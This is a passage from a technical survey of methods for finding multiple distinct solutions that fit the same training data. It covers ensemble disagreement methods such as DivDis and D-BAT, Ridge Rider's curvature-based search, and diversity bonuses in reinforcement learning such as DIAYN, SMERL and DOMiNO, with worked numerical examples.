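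The 23% came with a drop in average accuracy on held-out photographs of the original kind, from 92.0% to 81.6%. At least some of the networks therefore no longer fit the data well enough to count as alternatives to the standard run.

Scalable Ensemble Diversification, by Rubinstein and colleagues, makes the models disagree on training examples that the ensemble finds hard, so it needs no second dataset. The disagreement penalty on each example is weighted by the ensemble's loss on that example, divided by the square of the average loss in the batch. If the average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8. Early in training, when the average might be 4, an example with a loss of 16 gets a weight of only 1. The penalty therefore stays weak until the ensemble is good enough for its errors to show which examples are hard. To save computation, the method compares only one random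 pair of models per batch.

Rubinstein and colleagues averaged the outputs of five models trained this way and reached 48.7% accuracy on artistic versions of ImageNet objects, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary ensemble. But the best of the five scored 45.3% on its own, about the same as the 45.4% scored by the best member of an ensemble with varied training settings. The gain comes from combining the models, and there is no sign that any one of them found a better rule.

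More disagreement does not always mean more hypotheses. In the configuration that best detected corrupted photographs, the five models averaged 5.00 different answers per picture, even on ordinary validation photographs. When five models all give different answers, at most one can be right, so their average accuracy is at most 20%. Such models are useful for measuring uncertainty, but they are far outside the near-optimal set.

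Another substitute is to corrupt some of the training images. To detect unfamiliar images, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each training image with a probability of 30%, then trains several heads to label the clear images correctly and disagree on the blurred ones.

Hard or blurred examples don't solve the problem of complete correlation between animal and background, because the cows in them are still standing on grass. The animal rule and the background rule give the same answer on these pictures, so their mix rate remains 0, and heads that disagree must be using something else. Generated pictures can at least show a cow on sand, where the two rules give different answers.

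## Why adding more models does not cover every hypothesis

Most DivDis and D-BAT experiments train two models, but both methods can train more. If the first two miss a hypothesis, a third or a tenth might find it. Pagliardini and colleagues motivate D-BAT with a sketch of four models spread out across the set of hypotheses that fit the training data. If the models cover this set, the unknown correct hypothesis must be close to at least one of them.

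Adding more models works if the set of hypotheses is small. But a flexible enough network can produce any of the 2ⁿ lists of answers to *n* new yes-or-no questions, and Benoit and colleagues point out that covering them all might take exponentially many models. They also prove that a large and very diverse set of models can miss the right answers completely.

### Many different models, none of them right

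Their Proposition 2 concerns *n* new inputs with two possible labels. Whatever the true labels are, there is a set of 2*n* − 1 models that meets two conditions:

- any two of the models agree on at most half of the inputs;
- no model is right on more than half of them.

Suppose two new pictures both show cows on sand, and 0 means "cow" and 1 means "camel". The correct labels are 00, but three models label the pictures 01, 10 and 11. Together, the models give every possible pair of labels except the correct one. The first two models disagree on both pictures, and each agrees with the third on one. The first two each label one picture correctly, and the third labels neither correctly.

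With four pictures and true labels 0000, the seven models predict 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. With 1,024 pictures there are 2,047 models, and the best of them is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

The proof uses the Hadamard code from coding theory, a list of 2*n* strings of *n* bits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping every string in the positions where one chosen string differs from the true labels makes the chosen string equal to those labels. It does not change the number of differences between any two strings. Removing the chosen string therefore leaves 2*n* − 1 strings, each wrong on at least half of the inputs.

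(These codes exist when *n* is a power of two but not for every *n*, so the proposition is slightly too general as stated. With three pictures the largest such set has three models, not five.)

A similar result holds for more classes. For example, with three classes and nine pictures, there can be 26 models of which any two agree on at most a third of the pictures and none is right on more than a third.

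D-BAT's ideal pair gives no better guarantee. If two models contradict each other on every new picture, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies add up to 100%. One model must therefore score at least 50%, but disagreement alone does not guarantee a higher score.

### Why the methods find meaningful rules at all

The proposition shows that useless sets of models exist, but it does not show that training finds them. On Waterbirds, DivDis recovered a fairly good bird classifier with only two heads. Since the disagreement loss does not single out such rules, the network's inductive bias must. When the loss makes two models disagree, they tend to converge to different rules that are both easy to learn.

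Benoit and colleagues found evidence for this using an agreement score, which measures how consistently a kind of network learns a labeling. The labelings from D-BAT and DivDis scored about as high as the true labels and well above random ones.

However, a rule that a network learns easily may not mean anything to a person. One of these tests split the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five and used the group as the true label. The proxy was an arbitrary-looking labeling that networks learn very consistently. D-BAT reached only 60.1% accuracy on the true labels and DivDis 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The mix rate was one half, which is unfavorable for D-BAT but ideal for DivDis. Even with suitable unlabeled data, DivDis found a second rule that was easy for the network to learn but was not the intended one.

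### From two models to 64

For each method and dataset, Benoit and colleagues then took the second-best of ten combinations of architecture and pretraining and tested whether extra models could close the gap to the best combination. The table gives the accuracy of the best model found so far (worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, with bird and background completely correlated, and average accuracy for Office-Home).

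| Dataset and method | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models | Best combination, 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

The largest gain from extra models, 2.3 points for DivDis on Waterbirds, is well within the variation between seeds. The scores in the D-BAT rows can't fall as models are added, because D-BAT keeps its earlier models. On Waterbirds, its third, fourth and fifth models scored only about 45% each.

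Waterbirds has two planned cues, so two models would be enough if they found both cleanly. These models had a worst-group accuracy of 57% or less, so they had not found both cleanly, and a third model could have done much better. Adding heads can help when a dataset has more cues than heads, as it did on the four-cue collages.

Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds, and the accuracy of even the best head fell as the number of heads grew. Their preliminary explanation is that training stops minimizing the disagreement term properly beyond about eight heads, because DivDis averages the term over all pairs. With two heads there is only one pair, so the term is 0.69 if the heads are identical. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one identical pair adds only about 0.0003 to the average, and separating it barely lowers the loss. They suggest penalizing the most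 similar pair instead. If they are right, the decline reflects a weakness of this loss and is not evidence that there were no more hypotheses to find.

On ImageNet, Rubinstein and colleagues compared sets of 5 and 50 models trained with varied settings and no disagreement term. On artistic versions of the objects, the best single model scored 45.4% in the smaller set and 45.6% in the larger one. The score from averaging all the models' outputs rose more, from 46.5% to 48.5%. Adding 45 models made the combined answer more accurate but barely improved the best individual rule.

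The main counterexample comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained 20 linear DivDis heads on points in a square and did cover the lines that fit. But those lines differ only in angle, over a range of 90 degrees. If the 20 lines are evenly spaced, neighbors are less than five degrees apart, and any other line that fits disagrees with the nearest of the 20 on at most about 2% of the square. If describing a rule took three numbers instead of one, the same spacing would take 20³ = 8,000 models. The rules a deep network can learn can't be described by a short list of numbers, so they can't be covered this way.

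### The choice of network

The ten combinations in these experiments used two architectures. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole picture, while a vision transformer (ViT) divides the picture into patches and learns how they relate. Some networks started from random weights, and the others were first trained on ImageNet, either with its labels or on tasks that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture (MAE). The table shows five of the ten combinations, with the accuracy of the second model for D-BAT and of the best head for DivDis.

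| Network | Waterbirds: standard run | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard run | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.1% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
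| ViT, DINO (no labels) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

With either method, the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels did best on Waterbirds and the ViT pretrained with labels did best on Office-Home, each by roughly 10 to 20 points. On Waterbirds, DivDis with that same ViT did worse than a standard run.

ImageNet accuracy did not help predict which network would work. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best choice. DINO ranked third on ImageNet and almost completely failed with DivDis.

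The two datasets support different conclusions, though. On Office-Home, D-BAT's second model was never more than about six points better than a standard run of the same network, while standard runs ranged from 5% to 76% across the ten combinations. Most of the variation there is in how well each network classifies objects at all. Waterbirds is more informative about which hypotheses the methods find. Standard runs scored only 11.9% with the MAE network and 8.6% with ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but D-BAT raised the first to 55.5% and the second only to 15.0%. The bird rule fits the same training pictures in both cases, but only the MAE network came anywhere near learning it.

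### A test that reverses which network succeeds

The best network also depends on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues constructed a CIFAR-10 task on which changing the unlabeled data changes whether a ResNet18 (a smaller convolutional network) or a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple network with no built-in assumptions about image layout) performs better.

The true label was again which of two groups of five categories a picture belongs to. The researchers also took two artificial labelings from earlier work, one that MLPs learn especially consistently and one that ResNets do. They then built the task as follows:

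1. For training, keep only the pictures on which the true rule and both artificial rules agree, about 12,000 in all. A standard MLP run should then learn the MLP rule, and a standard ResNet run the ResNet rule.
2. Build one unlabeled set in which the MLP rule is always wrong and the ResNet rule is right half the time.
3. Build a second unlabeled set with the two rules' roles exchanged.
4. Train two D-BAT models with each architecture on each unlabeled set, and test them on new pictures with the same mix.

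| Unlabeled data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP rule always wrong, ResNet rule right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet rule always wrong, MLP rule right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

(The paper labels the first row "h* ⊥ h_MLP". The symbol often means "independent of", and one passage in the main text uses it that way, which swaps the two conditions. The table's caption and the appendix use it for "inversely correlated", and only that reading fits the results.)

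D-BAT needs a high mix rate, which explains the pattern. In the first row, the mix rate between the true rule and the rule that model 1 learns is 1 for the MLP but only one half for the ResNet. In the second row, it is one half for the MLP and 1 for the ResNet. As the researchers gradually changed the unlabeled set from the first kind to the second, the MLP's accuracy fell steadily towards chance while the ResNet's rose.

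A vision transformer and a ResNet18 also switched rank, but with smaller gaps. When the transformer's own rule was always wrong, the transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet18 scored 58.1%. When the ResNet18's rule was always wrong, the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet18 scored 79.0%.

The researchers deliberately built this worst case and compare it to an adversarial attack. They tested only D-BAT. The high scores do not prove that a model learned the object categories, because inverting the first model's answers on the test pictures would score just as well. Those pictures had the same mix as the unlabeled ones.

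### Mixing networks

Benoit and colleagues suggest using a different architecture and pretraining method for each hypothesis, though they did not test this. If each kind of network easily learns different rules, a mixed set of networks should learn more rules than a larger set of one kind.

There is some support for combining different kinds of models. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) trained models with different built-in preferences for features and let them label unlabeled pictures for one another. This could avoid a misleading cue even when one of the models relied on it heavily. But the aim was a single better classifier, not a list of alternatives. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) collects near-optimal models from several model classes and finds that the importance of each feature varies between classes as well as within them. A search within one class would miss the variation between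 classes.

Mixing model families may help less with large pretrained models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The average correlation was 0.67 for two models from the same family and 0.53 for two from different families, so switching families removed only about a fifth of the correlation. Some of the rest probably comes from questions that are hard for any model.

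Another option is to build a more useful bias into the loss. ACE trains its heads to disagree confidently, which pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few inputs. Daniels and colleagues argue that this favors human concepts if the boundaries of those concepts also lie in such regions. They appeal to the "natural abstractions hypothesis", roughly the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. An arbitrary labeling would usually have to separate very similar pictures, so this loss should penalize it. The argument depends on human concepts having such boundaries, and the tests of ACE mostly used datasets with two clear concepts, so they provide little evidence about longer lists of hypotheses.

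*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports less success with changing the loss. Its first diversity method overcame simplicity bias on the digit-and-vehicle pictures but was ineffective on harder tasks with more complex architectures. Directly penalizing similarity between models did not appear to help language models either, despite many variations. Focusing on difficult examples led either to the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or to misleading correlations. The paper concludes that these methods lack a way to pick out structured subsets of the data on which the models can usefully differ.

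## Finding different solutions through gradients and curvature

DivDis and D-BAT compare models by their answers, so they need unlabeled inputs on which the rules disagree. Teney and colleagues' 2021 method instead compares how the models' outputs respond to small changes in the input. Two models can respond differently to a training picture that they label the same way, so this method needs no unlabeled data. Ridge Rider also needs none. It does not change the training loss, but controls the direction in which training moves the weights.

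### Penalizing similar gradients

A model's input gradient is a list of numbers, one per input feature. Each number is the rate at which the model's score for its predicted class changes as that feature changes. For two classifiers gᵢ and gⱼ and an input h, the penalty is the dot product of their gradients:

δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

Teney and colleagues train many classifiers on the same data and add this penalty for every pair to the usual classification losses.

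Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers, one for the shape of the animal and one for the color of the ground, and computes a weighted sum of them. Its input gradient is its two weights. Two classifiers that use only the ground both have the gradient (0, 1), so the penalty for that pair is 1. A classifier that uses only the animal has the gradient (1, 0), so pairing it with either of them gives a penalty of 0. All three label a cow on grass correctly, but the penalty distinguishes the animal classifier from the other two without a picture of a cow on sand.

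Real images offer easier ways to lower the penalty. One classifier could use the upper half of a handwritten digit and another the lower half. Their gradients would involve different pixels, so the penalty would be zero even though both rely on the digit. Larger images offer more ways to do this, which fits Lee and colleagues' result that the method found only the digit when they doubled the width and height of the four-cue collages.

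On the original small collages, the method did find other cues. A standard run uses the digit and does no better than guessing (50%) on the other three pictures. The best model for each cue scored an average of 73.7% in a set of 8 models and 72.9% in a set of 16. The larger set did better on clothing and objects but scored 10 points lower on house numbers, so doubling the number of models changed which cues they found more than how many. Training on each cue separately can give an average of 83.9%, so even the larger set missed much of the available information.

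The collage classifiers worked directly on pixels. For two other datasets, one of photographs and one that also includes paintings, cartoons and sketches, Teney and colleagues trained small classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network. This saves a lot of computation because the classifiers share one set of features, but it also limits what they can learn. If the pretrained network produces the same features for a cow on sand and a camel on sand, every classifier must give the two pictures the same label, and no diversity penalty can recover the animal rule.

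### A loss with four equally good minima

*Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) uses the curvature of the loss to find different solutions. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction where the loss falls fastest, so it can miss good solutions in directions where the loss falls more slowly at first.

Take a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = −2x² − y²/2 + x⁴/4 + y⁴/64 + x²y²/4.

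It has four minima, all with the same loss. The table also shows its curvature, which is positive where the loss bends upward and negative where it bends downward.

| Point (x, y) | Loss | Curvature along x | Curvature along y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | −4 | 8 | 1 |
| (0, 4) and (0, −4) | −4 | 4 | 2 |

The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. At the points in the table, the eigenvectors lie along the x and y axes.

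A saddle point has zero gradient, negative curvature in some directions and positive curvature in others, like a mountain pass. (The origin here is strictly a maximum, since both curvatures are negative. Adding z² to the loss, with z a third weight, would make it a saddle and change nothing else.)

The gradient is zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent does not move if it starts exactly there. If it starts at (0.01, 0.01) with a step size of 0.1, each step near the origin multiplies x by 1.4 and y by 1.1. After ten steps x is about 0.29 and y about 0.026, and the run goes on to (2, 0). Even a run that starts at (0.001, 0.1) ends at (2, 0). With very small steps and y starting at 0.1, gradient descent reaches (0, 4) only if x starts within about 0.000008 of zero. Runs with new random seeds would therefore end at x = 2 or x = −2 almost every time, although the other two minima are just as good.

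Following the second eigenvector from the origin means moving along y while x stays at zero. The curvature along y rises as y grows and reaches zero at about y = 2.31. From there, gradient descent can finish the path to (0, 4) for any starting x between about −1.15 and 1.15, so small errors in x no longer matter. Following the eigenvector in the opposite direction leads to (0, −4).

### Branching, tracking and recording

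Ridge Rider turns this into a search. Parker-Holder and colleagues call the path along an eigenvector a ridge. The exact version works as follows:

1. Find a starting point with a very small gradient that the symmetries of the problem leave unchanged.
2. Compute the Hessian and its eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. Each gives two ridges, one in each direction. Add them to a list of ridges to explore, perhaps keeping only those with the most negative curvature.
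3. Pick a ridge from the list and take a small step along it.
4. Compute the Hessian again at the new point. Choose the eigenvector that overlaps most with the previous one, and take the next step along that.
5. Stop when, for example, the curvature is no longer negative, the loss stops falling or the eigenvector has turned too sharply. Add any new ridges at this point to the list.
6. Where no direction has negative curvature, use gradient descent to reach a minimum.

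Ridge Rider can explore the branches breadth-first, depth-first or in random order. For each solution, it records a "fingerprint", the rank of the eigenvector it followed at each branching point. In the example, the fingerprint [1] leads to x = ±2 and [2] leads to y = ±4. The fingerprint [2, 1] would mean following the second eigenvector and then, at the next branching point, the first.

Step 4 matches eigenvectors by overlap because their ranking by curvature can change along the path. On the path to (0, 4), the curvature along x starts lower than the curvature along y but becomes higher after about y = 3.10. A method that always followed the eigenvector with the second-lowest curvature would turn 90 degrees there.

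The symmetric starting point helps avoid duplicate solutions. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, gives different weights but the same function. At a point that such swaps leave unchanged, the duplicate directions have equal curvature, and exploring one of them is enough. For a neural network, small random weights near zero approximate such a point. For a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, the researchers look for a starting policy with a small gradient and action probabilities that are as even as possible.

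### When the loss is sure to fall

Moving along an eigenvector ignores the steepest way down, so it is not obvious that the loss keeps falling. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. Let e be the current eigenvector and α the step size, and define three more quantities:

- γ, between 0 and 1, is a lower bound on how closely the gradient lines up with e. The gradient's component along e must be at least γ times its length.
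- Δ is the gap between e's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue.
- β is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes as the weights move.

If α is at most Δγ²/(16β), two steps lower the loss by at least γα times the length of the gradient.

With γ = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and β = 1, the largest allowed step is about 0.0016. The gap matters because a tiny change in the weights can sharply rotate eigenvectors with nearly equal curvature, and then the method may lose its ridge. (The main text defines β as a bound on the Hessian itself, but the proof uses a bound on its rate of change. The proof also relies on negative curvature along e.)

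The theorem guarantees nothing at the saddle, where the gradient is zero, so the first steps rely on a rougher argument. After several small steps, the gradient is approximately a sum of the eigenvectors followed so far, each weighted by its curvature. The loss therefore keeps falling as long as the curvature stays negative and the eigenvectors keep pointing in similar directions.

Following a ridge doesn't guarantee a good or a new hypothesis. The loss can fall at every step along a ridge and still end well above the best loss, and two ridges can lead to networks that follow the same rule.

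### Avoiding the full Hessian

A small network for handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 128 units, has about 100,000 weights. Its Hessian has about 10 billion entries, too many to recompute after every step. The approximate version of Ridge Rider uses Hessian-vector products instead. Standard software can compute the product of the Hessian and any vector v without building the matrix, by taking the gradient of the dot product ∇L · v.

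At a branching point, the power method uses these products to estimate the eigenvectors with the most negative curvature. After each step along a ridge, an inner loop of gradient descent corrects the eigenvector e and its eigenvalue λ by reducing

‖(1/λ)He/‖e‖ − e/‖e‖‖².

This is zero exactly when e is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Since the weights have moved only a little, the previous e is a good starting guess.

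Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that the inner loop converges exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the same gap Δ. Their bound guarantees a 96% overlap with the true eigenvector after 50 inner steps if Δ is at least 0.25, but only after about 1,300 steps if Δ is 0.01.

### Counting solutions in a tree

The clearest test is a small reinforcement learning task. An agent starts at the root of a binary tree and chooses left or right at each node until it reaches an end point with a reward of 10 or −1. Every end point worth 10 gives a separate best solution. Because the researchers generated the trees, they could compare the solutions a method found with the complete list, as is also possible with the decision trees of Xin and colleagues.

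The Ridge Rider experiments used 20 random trees at each of four depths (4, 6, 8 and 10), with the same number of steps for every method. Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the solutions. Gradient descent found at most 50%, whether it started at random points or at the saddle. Following random directions from the saddle also did poorly, so Ridge Rider's advantage comes from following the eigenvectors and not merely from going in different directions.

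Tracking the eigenvectors mattered less here. On trees of depth 12, a version that kept moving in its original directions was competitive with the full method. When the researchers estimated the Hessian from 100 sampled runs through the tree instead of computing it exactly, Ridge Rider still found more solutions than a standard reinforcement learning method, most clearly at depths 4 and 6.

The solutions in a tree differ visibly during training, because the agent takes a different route to each reward. The goals in CoinRun are harder to separate, because agents that pursue different goals can behave identically on every training level. The tree results show that Ridge Rider can find many routes to the same reward, but the researchers did not test it on goals that lead to different behavior only in new levels.

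A coordination game tested whether fingerprints handle duplicates correctly. Two players who cannot communicate each pick one of ten levers and receive its payoff only if they match. Seven levers have a payoff of 1, two have 0.8 and one has 0.6. If both players pick at random among the seven best levers, they match a seventh of the time, for an average payoff of about 0.14. Picking at random between the two 0.8 levers gives an average of 0.4, and both picking the 0.6 lever always gives 0.6.

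The equal levers produce equal eigenvalues, so their order varies arbitrarily from run to run. The 0.6 lever has no duplicate, so its fingerprint leads to the same choice every time. Parker-Holder and colleagues ran the search 25 times and compared the average payoffs of players from different runs. The 0.6 lever's fingerprint had the highest average, 0.6, so the method found the asymmetry between the levers without being given a description of it.

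### Handwritten and colored digits

On MNIST, the approximate version reached about 98% accuracy on both training and test images. Tracking was essential this time, because accuracy without it never exceeded 90% in a large search over settings. With random directions, accuracy did not exceed 30%, even when the researchers chose the sign that lowered the loss.

The starting ridge changed the order in which the network learned the digits. Ridges with the most negative curvature led it to learn 0 and 1 first, intermediate ridges led it to learn 2 and 3 first, and ridges ranked below about 30th led it to learn 8 first. This is good evidence that different eigenvectors correspond to different features early in training. But a network that learns 8 first may still end up as a similar classifier to one that learns 0 first, and the experiment did not measure how the finished networks differ on unusual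 inputs.

Colored MNIST has two competing rules for predicting the label, one based on shape and the other on color. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape rule is right 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green. Color matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test data.

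To adapt Ridge Rider to this task, the researchers split the network into a part that computes features and a part in which the method follows a ridge. They then trained the features so that one direction had the same negative curvature in both environments. The shape rule is equally reliable in both environments, but color is more reliable in one than in the other, so a direction that strengthens the use of color should have a different curvature in each.

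| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider, two environments | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Ideal shape rule | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky et al.) also uses the two environments. It searches for features on which the same classifier works best in both.

Ridge Rider avoided most of the standard run's dependence on color. It probably still used color somewhat, because its test accuracy was about seven points below its training accuracy, and a pure shape rule would score the same on both. Parker-Holder and colleagues say the result is in line with methods that find the shape rule, but invariant risk minimization did better with the same kind of information.

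This experiment also provides little evidence about listing hypotheses. The color rule is right on 85% of the pooled training examples and the shape rule on 75%, so a near-optimal set with a small tolerance would exclude the shape rule. The comparison between environments, rather than pooled accuracy, favored shape. The modified method followed a single ridge and returned one classifier, so its output did not include both rules.

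### Noise, scale and cost

Parker-Holder and colleagues write that harder problems will require handling noise. Large networks train on small random batches, and each batch gives a slightly different Hessian. If two eigenvalues are close, the difference between batches may move the search from one ridge to another. The MNIST run that reached 98% used batches of 2,236 images and 236 inner updates of the eigenvector for every weight update.

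They also need better ways to compute eigenvectors in the middle of the ranking. The power method finds the most extreme ones efficiently, but if the animal rule lies along the 500th eigenvector, a search limited to the top six at each branching point may never come near it. Widening the search soon requires a lot of computation. Even six eigenvectors give 12 ridges at each branching point, so five successive branchings give 12⁵, or about 249,000, paths.

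Ranking solutions by curvature provides information that a random search does not. In the two-weight example, gradient descent nearly always reaches the solution with fingerprint [1], so curvature rank might help predict what a standard run will learn.

Later work reduced the computation somewhat. Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, estimate the same eigenvectors from the update rule of gradient descent. Each update stretches the directions of most negative curvature the most, and finding the largest eigenvalues of the update is simpler than finding the most negative ones of the Hessian. With 100,000 Hessian-vector products, following these directions gave 89% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 83% for the original procedure. With a million, the figures were 93% and 91%. They note that ordinary training easily reaches 100% on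 the training images, so both versions remain a very inefficient way to train even a small classifier.

They also suggest a way to choose among several saddles, which the original paper left open. For ordinary training, it amounts to adding up the sizes of the negative curvatures at each saddle and starting where the sum is largest. In the two-weight example, the sum is 5 at the origin and 1.18 at another saddle near (1.15, 2.31), which lies between the minima at (2, 0) and (0, 4). A search that started at this second saddle would reach those two minima and miss the two with negative coordinates.

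### Several agents with different losses

Lorraine and colleagues mainly aimed to extend Ridge Rider to differentiable games, in which several agents each adjust their own parameters to lower their own loss. One agent's improvement can undo another's, so training may cycle. The matrix that replaces the Hessian is generally not symmetric and can have complex eigenvalues, which describe this rotation and which the original method cannot follow. The boundary between two outcomes also may not lie near a point with zero gradient, so searching for a saddle may miss it.

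Generalized Ridge Rider looks for bifurcations, places where a tiny change in the starting parameters leads to a very different outcome. It measures how quickly two training runs with nearly identical starting parameters move apart, using a quantity based on the Lyapunov exponent from dynamical systems. It adjusts the starting point to make this separation as fast as possible, moves a short distance in each of the most unstable directions, and then continues with an ordinary optimizer.

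They tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Each player's loss is about 2 if both end up defecting and about 1 if both end up cooperating. LOLA, in the table, is an optimizer that accounts for the other player's learning.

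| Search | Range of the first player's loss |
|---|---|
| 20 random starts, ordinary gradients | 1.997 to 1.998 |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000 to 1.396 |
| Branching from one random start | 2.000 to 2.000 |
| Generalized Ridge Rider, ordinary gradients | 1.000 to 2.000 |
| Generalized Ridge Rider, LOLA | 1.000 to 2.000 |

Only Generalized Ridge Rider found both mutual defection and cooperation with a single optimizer. Branching from a random start found mutual defection every time, so the starting point was essential. Ordinary gradients never found cooperation from 20 random starts, although cooperation has half the loss of defection.

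## Finding several policies for one reinforcement learning task

Just as several classifiers can fit the same labels, several reinforcement learning policies can earn the same reward. Ridge Rider's tree task was one example, with a different route to each reward. Most methods for finding such policies keep the optimizer unchanged and add a bonus for behaving differently. Researchers built these methods mainly to make robots more adaptable. They are good at finding different ways to do a task, but the policies they find may not have different goals.

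A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and a policy's return is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the policy's state-action occupancy is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A policy's occupancy of state *s* and action *a* is the discounted share of time it spends in *s* taking *a*. The sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action, equals the return up to a constant factor. Many occupancies can give the same return.

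### Four meanings of "different"

Policies can differ in their actions without any visible effect. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that grips a cup more or less firmly while the cup stays still. Policies can also visit different states, or reach different outcomes, such as two exits that give the same reward. Finally, they can have different goals, meaning they would pursue different things if circumstances changed.

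For example, an agent might start at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid with a wall in the middle cell and the exit at the top right. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The upper route goes up twice and then right twice, and the lower route goes right twice and then up twice. Both take four steps, so they have the same return. Between the start and the exit, each route passes through three cells that the other avoids.

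These two policies behave about as differently as two successful policies can in this grid, but both reach the exit, so their different routes are not evidence of different goals.

### Skills that an observer can recognize

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DIAYN, trains one network to act as several policies, which they call skills. It uses no task reward:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a skill label *z* at random. The policy receives this label as an extra input throughout the episode.
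2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess the label from each state the agent visits.
3. Reward the policy with ln q(z|s) − ln p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing it.

With two labels in the grid, a perfect discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct label in any cell that only one route uses. The reward there is ln 1 − ln ½, or 0.69. At the start and the exit, which both routes use, it assigns each label probability ½, so the reward is zero. The rewards along each route total about 2.08.

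The full objective is

I(S; Z) + H(A|S) − I(A; Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z),

where I is mutual information, H is entropy (a measure of randomness), and S, A and Z are the state, action and label. DivDis minimizes the mutual information between two heads' answers, whereas DIAYN maximizes the mutual information between labels and states. The last term makes each skill act as randomly as it can. Without it, a tiny difference in position would be enough to identify a skill. A skill that acts randomly has to stay well away from the others to remain recognizable.

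With DIAYN, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. But the objective doesn't favor skills that are useful for a particular task. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in a small grid like this one, the best solution divides the cells evenly between the skills and has each skill spend equal time in all its cells, so neither skill is trained to head for the exit.

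### Bonuses that depend on the return

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, add DIAYN's bonus to the task reward, but only for policies that already do well. Their method, SMERL, uses the reward

r + α · 1[R(z) ≥ R\* − ε] · (ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)).

Here r is the task reward, R(z) is the return of the policy with label *z*, and R\* is the best return, estimated from a standard run. The bracket equals 1 when the return is within ε of the best and 0 otherwise. A policy that wanders around the grid therefore gets no bonus until it learns to reach the exit. Six SMERL policies took distinct paths to a single target on an open plane, while nearly all the paths from ordinary training were straight lines.

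DOMiNO, introduced by Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, makes the return a constraint:

maximize ½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², subject to return(i) ≥ α v\* for every policy i.

The vector ψᵢ holds policy i's average features, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. With one feature per grid cell, ψᵢ is the share of time the policy spends in each cell. Ignoring discounting, each policy spends a fifth of its time in each of the five cells on its route. The routes differ in six cells, so the squared distance between their vectors is 6 × (1/5)² = 0.24.

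To increase this distance, DOMiNO gives policy i a bonus of φ(s) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ), where φ(s) is the feature vector of the current state and j is the policy closest to i. A policy on the upper route gets 0.2 in each cell that only it visits, and would lose 0.2 for entering a cell on the lower route. Comparing each policy only with the closest one resembles what Benoit and colleagues suggested for DivDis with many heads.

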